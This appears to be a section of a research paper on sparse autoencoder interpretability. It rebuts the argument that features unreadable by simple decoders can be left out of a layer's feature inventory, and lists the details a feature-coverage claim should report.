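Someone defending a coverage claim could argue that features don't matter if no low-compute decoder can read them. The next layer of the network applies linear maps and simple nonlinearities to h, so its limits resemble those of a probe. On this argument, the next layer can't use such features either, so an inventory can leave them out.

A result by Adler and Shavit, cited by Shi and colleagues, gives this some theoretical support. For certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them, so a layer may have room for more features than the network can work with. But the argument leaves out three things about how networks read features.

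First, the next layer doesn't have to read every feature. In the running example, reading all of them with a cut-off of 1/2 gives about 690 false detections per input. But a neuron that reads one inactive feature makes a false detection only 0.07% of the time, so a thousand such neurons make about 0.7 per input. The threshold for reading every feature cleanly is therefore much stricter than the next layer needs, since that layer may need only some features, and only on certain inputs.

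Later layers can also compute over several steps. In the running example, each round of approximate message passing cuts the interference variance by at least two thirds, and a network with dozens of layers could in principle do something similar for the features it needs. No one has shown that trained networks do this. A transformer can also combine tokens through attention. If a feature stays active for 20 tokens while the interference varies independently from token to token, averaging over those tokens reduces the standard deviation of the interference from 0.156 to 0.035.

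Finally, many weak features can have a large effect together. Suppose 2,000 features of strength 0.1 are active in 4,096 dimensions, and a neuron's weight vector has length 1 and points along the sum of their directions. Each feature contributes only about 0.002 to the neuron's input, but together they contribute about 4.5. The interference from 100 other features of strength 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.16. The combined effect of the weak features is therefore easy to distinguish from the interference, even though an earlier section estimated that a sparse decoder would find about 40 of 2,000 such features.

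A sparse dictionary represents the sum of the 2,000 features poorly, even if we consider the sum the real feature and think a good dictionary should have an entry for it. This is because the sum varies gradually and may be nonzero on most inputs. For example, if only half of the features are active, the neuron's input is about half as large.

The experiments on reconstruction error show that a model depends on what an SAE leaves out. They don't directly refute the usability argument, because a different one-step readout might have found the missing features. But a particular decoder's failure to find a feature isn't enough reason to dismiss it. To justify leaving it out, researchers would have to change the feature, alone and together with others, and find that the model's output stays the same.

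### What a coverage claim should state

A claim to have found a share of a layer's features means little without five pieces of information:

- **Decoder:** whether the results come from the trained encoder or from per-input sparse coding, since their thresholds differ several-fold.
- **Range of k:** how many features can be active before the decoder starts to fail, and what share of tokens are within that range.
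- **Minimum strength:** how strong a feature must be for the decoder to detect it, relative to the noise and the other active features.
- **Frequency:** how common a feature must be for the dictionary to have learned it, and whether the stated share counts features or occurrences.
- **Test:** what evidence supports the figures, and what a random baseline scores on the same measures.

Some of these are fairly easy to measure. A developer can add a known dictionary direction to real activations at different strengths and record how often the decoder detects it. This tests the decoder, but not whether the direction is one of the model's own. To test the dictionary, the developer can list concepts that the model can demonstrably use before searching for their entries. If 100 concepts chosen at random from a population all have entries, up to about 3% of that population could still be missing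 from the dictionary, at 95% confidence.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three random baselines on the same data as any new SAE, repeating the runs where possible and comparing each measure separately. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that descriptions of entries should pass tests on closely related text that lacks the property they describe.

A defensible claim might read as follows (the numbers are invented): "In layer 20, on tokens with at most 150 active entries, our encoder detects 90% of features added at a strength of at least 0.5. The dictionary has entries for 70 of 100 preselected concepts that occur at least once per 100,000 tokens, compared with 15 for a random dictionary. We have not tested rarer concepts."
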